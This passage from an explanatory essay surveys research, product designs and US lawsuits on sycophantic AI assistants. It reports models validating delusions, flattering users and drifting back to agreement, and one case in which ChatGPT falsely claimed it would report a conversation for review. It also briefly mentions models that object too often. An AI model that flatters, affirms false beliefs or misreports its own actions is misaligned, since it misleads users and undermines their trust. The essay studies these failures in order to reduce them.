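The company would also have to run its trial for long enough. Suppose subscribers dislike candour at first but come to value it, so that 88.5% renew each of the first three times and 91.5% each time after that. After three renewals, 69% of them would remain, compared with 73% of those with the agreeable assistant. A company that stopped the trial then would drop the candid version, even though its subscriptions would have lasted 10.8 months on average, against 10 for the agreeable one.

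## Which product designs and rules could support candid AI?

If a long trial showed that subscribers stay longer with a candid assistant, AI companies would have good reason to offer one. Where users prefer agreement, the best remedy depends on why they prefer it. Users who take agreement as a sign of skill need to find out who was right, while those who simply enjoy it might accept a correction from a kinder assistant. The reforms that did most to make human advisers candid stopped clients from choosing their own advisers, which is hard to do with AI because anyone can open another chatbot.

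### Showing users who was right

Suppose a freelance designer tells her AI assistant that a project will take five weeks, and it replies that nine is more likely. She may think less of it at first. But if it saved both estimates and showed them to her when she finished, she could judge its advice by how long the project took. The company that makes the assistant could also ask her to rate the advice then, instead of seconds after she read it.

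Companies train models on ratings, so the timing of those ratings matters. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) had an AI play users who rated advice about shopping, restaurants or online courses only after seeing a simulated, plausible outcome of following it. In later tests with people, models trained on these ratings served them better than models trained on immediate ratings.

The main objection is that many outcomes never become visible. If an assistant talks someone out of buying a house with weak foundations, she won't see the walls crack, so she may never have proof that the warning was needed. Quarrels rarely produce a clear result either. A company could also show users only the cases in which its assistant was right.

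Companies can also change who rates the replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human ratings. Overall, raters only slightly preferred the more agreeable reply, often because the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on replies. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study their values, it lost two points more often than it won. The collections contained different questions and replies, so the choice of raters may not explain all of the difference.

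### Keeping the warmth without the agreement

An assistant could comfort a user without changing its verdict, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggests that this is possible even in hard cases. The paper simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and users who either had delusions or were only distressed. The risky replies were those that accepted or rehearsed the false belief, not those that only expressed sympathy. Models were less likely to confirm the delusion when asked to assess the conversation for signs of delusion and given explicit guidance on how to respond.

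A warmer tone may not make users like an unwelcome verdict any better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it made no significant difference to the preference for agreement. Training a model to be warm without making it more agreeable is also hard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

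Their own experiment shows one way this could happen. They had one AI write instructions for another to use in scoring a model's replies during training. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when users had the facts wrong. A small model trained to be supportive agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite value. The average gap was 3 points across 20 values the researchers had picked as likely to cause trouble, while 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. A company could avoid the problem by scoring kindness and accuracy separately.

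### Can a setting make an assistant more critical?

A critic setting lets people who want candour have it without imposing it on everyone. The simplest version is a standing instruction, like those Reddit users write for themselves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested a gentle instruction to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and a firmer one that includes the line "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

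In a Georgia Tech simulation described in October 2026, telling the model not to merely agree cut its validation of delusions by 73.8%. A model that had validated 40 of every 100 delusional messages would then validate about 10. But simulated users can't get annoyed and leave, so the result shows that developers can make a model more candid, but not whether people would keep using it.

The effect may also wear off. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, told models partway through a simulated conversation to be honest. They challenged the user's claims, then returned to affirming them within a few turns, although they could criticise the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement causes it to resume affirming the claims, but hasn't tested this, and most of the experiments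 used a single model.

Evidence from real conversations is consistent with that suspicion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. A critic setting might therefore work better if the product repeated its instruction with every message, or had a second model check replies without seeing the earlier conversation.

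A product could also reword the user's message. A chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question, according to a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute described in an Associated Press story carried by The Washington Times (2026). "My brother is being unreasonable about the will" might become "Is my brother being unreasonable about the will?" The user wouldn't have to change any settings or even know about the rewording.

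### Will people leave it switched on?

OpenAI could count how many people who choose ChatGPT's "candid" personality later switch it off. But few people may look for such a setting, just as few kept selecting GPT-4o from a sub-menu after the protests.

Making candour the default would reach far more people. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. They found in 2001 that 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired shortly before the change. But people can forget a savings plan for years, while they notice a chatbot's candour every time it contradicts them. They may turn candour off or switch to another company's chatbot.

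That second possibility makes a candid default risky for the first company to try it. OpenAI's managers worried about losing users after they made ChatGPT less agreeable, and soon made it friendlier. If several companies changed their defaults together, each would face less risk of losing users.

### Does getting to know the user make it worse?

Personalisation could make an AI less candid, even if it is candid by default. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, sometimes preceded by a paragraph describing that user. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement from roughly 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user rather than to the extra text.

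The models were also most agreeable with users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement. When given no personal description of the user, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from such users, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to disagreement.

Real conversations show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving models short profiles based on students' real chats increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so a model can have information about a user without becoming more flattering.

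How a product stores memories can also affect its candour. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models using memory systems, which extract details from past chats, were more sycophantic than models that simply read the chats. The extraction step caused much of the increase, perhaps because it kept the user's beliefs and lost the assistant's objections. The paper proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the history instead of extracting details from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products could leave out the user's profile when a question calls for a factual correction. That would avoid some flattery, but an assistant that ignored a user's medical history could give worse advice.

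### Checking the answers people like

In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, assistants drift towards agreement because users check surprising answers more often than welcome ones. A product could correct this by prompting users to verify randomly chosen answers, much as Gujarat's back-checks verified randomly chosen pollution readings. For example, the designer might see a link to typical project times when the assistant accepts her five-week estimate.

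In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of slowing people down when they use an AI's advice. Some of the 199 participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People were less likely to follow bad suggestions with these designs than when they were simply given an explanation of the AI's reasoning. But they rated the most helpful designs lowest, so a company that removed unpopular features would remove the most effective ones.

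Users have less to do when an assistant shows them the opposing case. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston followed up the death-penalty experiment by asking some people whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair. An assistant could ask a similar question, or put the best argument against a plan beside the best argument for it. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are encouraging, since even a fairly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first leaning when it included opposing arguments.

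Requiring every statement to be true wouldn't have the same effect, because an assistant can mislead a user by choosing only the facts that support her view. But giving both sides can also mislead. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a model brings up irrelevant exceptions to make a false claim seem more credible. A user who thinks vaccines cause autism needs a correction, and a list of arguments on each side would make the question look more open than it is.

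### Buyers who aren't the user

An employer, hospital or school that buys an assistant for other people may want it to correct them even when they would rather not be corrected. In medicine, for example, researchers warn in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) that a sycophantic assistant could lead doctors to confirm their first hunch about a diagnosis instead of exploring further. A resulting mistake would harm both the hospital and the patient.

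Before buying an AI assistant, a hospital could test whether it defers to doctors' guesses. It could give the assistant the same case notes twice, once with a doctor who suspects pneumonia and once with a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung, then count how often the diagnosis follows the doctor's hunch. Health buyers can also use specialised tests. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) checks whether models in mental-health conversations go along with harmful or irresponsible actions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated patients, including one with depression who presses the AI to agree that nothing will ever improve.

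But institutions may want agreement too. A school that judges a tutoring assistant by how much pupils use it has much the same incentive as a company that counts return visits. Pupils and employees can also take their questions to a more agreeable chatbot on their phones. And an employer may think some flattery is useful. The MIT researchers LaMontagne interviewed suggest that a company might want more encouragement for nervous new staff and less for an experienced manager. They are testing whether people make better decisions when the level of sycophancy suits them.

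### What can independent tests tell buyers?

These buyers can learn a lot from published tests because models differ so much. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without personalisation, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another study, in which seven models affirmed a falsehood that the user kept repeating in 0.08% to 12.3% of replies. Some models accepted the falsehood, rejected it and then accepted it again, which a test with one question per conversation would miss.

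But a score may not describe the product someone uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both the ChatGPT that consumers use and the versions OpenAI sells to developers, since the two can behave differently. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that earlier tests of how chatbots handle delusions weren't based on conversations with real users.

A model can also score low for sycophancy while objecting too often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure counts failures to challenge a mistaken claim, but not challenges to a correct one, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. A buyer also needs to know how often a model's objections are wrong. Suppose an assistant reviews 100 business plans, of which 20 have a serious flaw. If it objects to 18 of the flawed plans and 24 of the sound ones, it has caught nearly all the flawed plans, but more than half of its objections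 are wrong.

The testers' independence also matters. Meta built the test that produced the wide range above, and two of the 14 models tested were Meta's own. Nothing suggests this biased the results, and the company published its code. But if AI companies chose and paid their testers, they could shop for a lenient one, as some companies do with auditors.

### What the law reaches

The lawsuits against AI companies mostly concern serious harm, with ordinary flattery alleged as one cause. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI says it has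 built strong protections for young people and will keep improving them. All of the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The states are using consumer protection laws, which generally forbid companies to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. These laws fit a false statement about the product better than they fit flattery. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) gives the example of Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions, he asked it to report the problem to OpenAI, and it falsely said it would pass the conversation on for review. By contrast, if ChatGPT tells someone that her mediocre business plan is brilliant, it makes no claim about itself, and a court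 may struggle to value the harm.

Florida's case comes closer to everyday use, because the Attorney General's suit, filed in June, lists users' loss of critical thinking among the harms, alongside suicides and killings. Other suits are further from everyday use. Texas accuses OpenAI of giving harmful advice and addicting children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental models.

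Private lawsuits focus on sycophancy, but they too depend on severe harm. Brooks's amended complaint, published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), calls ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" by design and alleges that it drew a man with no history of mental illness into a crisis in which he lost money and his reputation. His was one of seven suits that, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

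These cases could still change what ordinary users hear. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly require tests for sycophancy before each release. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand better safeguards and testing. Their letter raised concerns about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to FeedBagel's *State Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Their Chatbots May Violate State Laws*. The subpoena OpenAI received in June 2026 also covers sycophancy, but Uko notes that it seeks information and doesn't accuse the company of wrongdoing.

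Legislation has mostly dealt with other dangers, as the examples below show.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Would it reach everyday flattery of adults? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025 | Responses to suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the companion isn't human | No |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for children | No |
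| California's AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | Companion chatbots that put validating a child ahead of accuracy or safety | No, and it never took effect |
| North Carolina's SB 624, proposed in 2025 | A duty of loyalty to chatbot users | Possibly |

A California bill came closest to banning sycophancy outright, but only in chatbots used by children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using these chatbots at all.

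A duty of loyalty would forbid a company from designing a chatbot in ways that seriously conflict with its users' best interests, somewhat as fiduciary rules bind some financial advisers. If a company's trials showed that a flattering version brought people back more often but led them to make worse decisions, releasing that version might breach the duty, even if no single user could prove a large loss. However, judges would have to decide what is in a user's best interest. A company that feared lawsuits might also have its chatbot refuse to discuss divorce or investments, leaving users with no advice.

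State rules may not last. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* that in March 2026 the White House proposed a national policy that would override them if Congress adopted it. A more modest rule would require companies to publish test results and leave the choice to buyers. Stanford HAI describes researchers' proposals for companies to be more open about how they tune their models for safety, and for tests of whether a model encourages delusions.

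### Should anyone discourage comfort?

Any rule against sycophancy must define it, and researchers disagree on the definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only agreement with something that deserved correction. *The Silicon Mirror* also counts strong praise before a correction, if it would make someone seeking confirmation feel validated. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides sycophancy into five modes. An assistant that tells a user "You've clearly worked hard on this, but the figures don't add up" might pass one test and fail another. A regulator could avoid some of this disagreement by starting with mistaken factual claims, though that would leave out quarrels, where the demand for candour seems weakest.

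A rule could also make assistants stubborn. A model that never changes its answer under pressure will keep a wrong answer when the user is right, and a user who can't judge the answer may mistake the model's firmness for knowledge. A candid assistant would also say how sure it is and admit when the user has the better argument.

Even if an assistant were always right, some adults would prefer comfort. A man whose wife has just died may want to hear that he did everything he could, and doesn't need to be told whether he should have called the doctor sooner. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, compares choosing an AI's personality to choosing friends. This preference for comfort is a good reason to let people turn candour down and to be wary of a law that would stop them.

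The argument from choice is weaker when people don't know what they have chosen. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic assistant objective or fair, so their preference for it wasn't an informed choice of comfort over candour. A setting labelled "supportive: may not point out your mistakes" would give users that choice, if the label was accurate. It would do less for other people affected by the advice, such as a sister who never gets an apology. A person experiencing a delusion may also be unable to make an informed choice. A company could therefore reasonably let users switch off criticism of their poetry but not every challenge to a dangerous belief.
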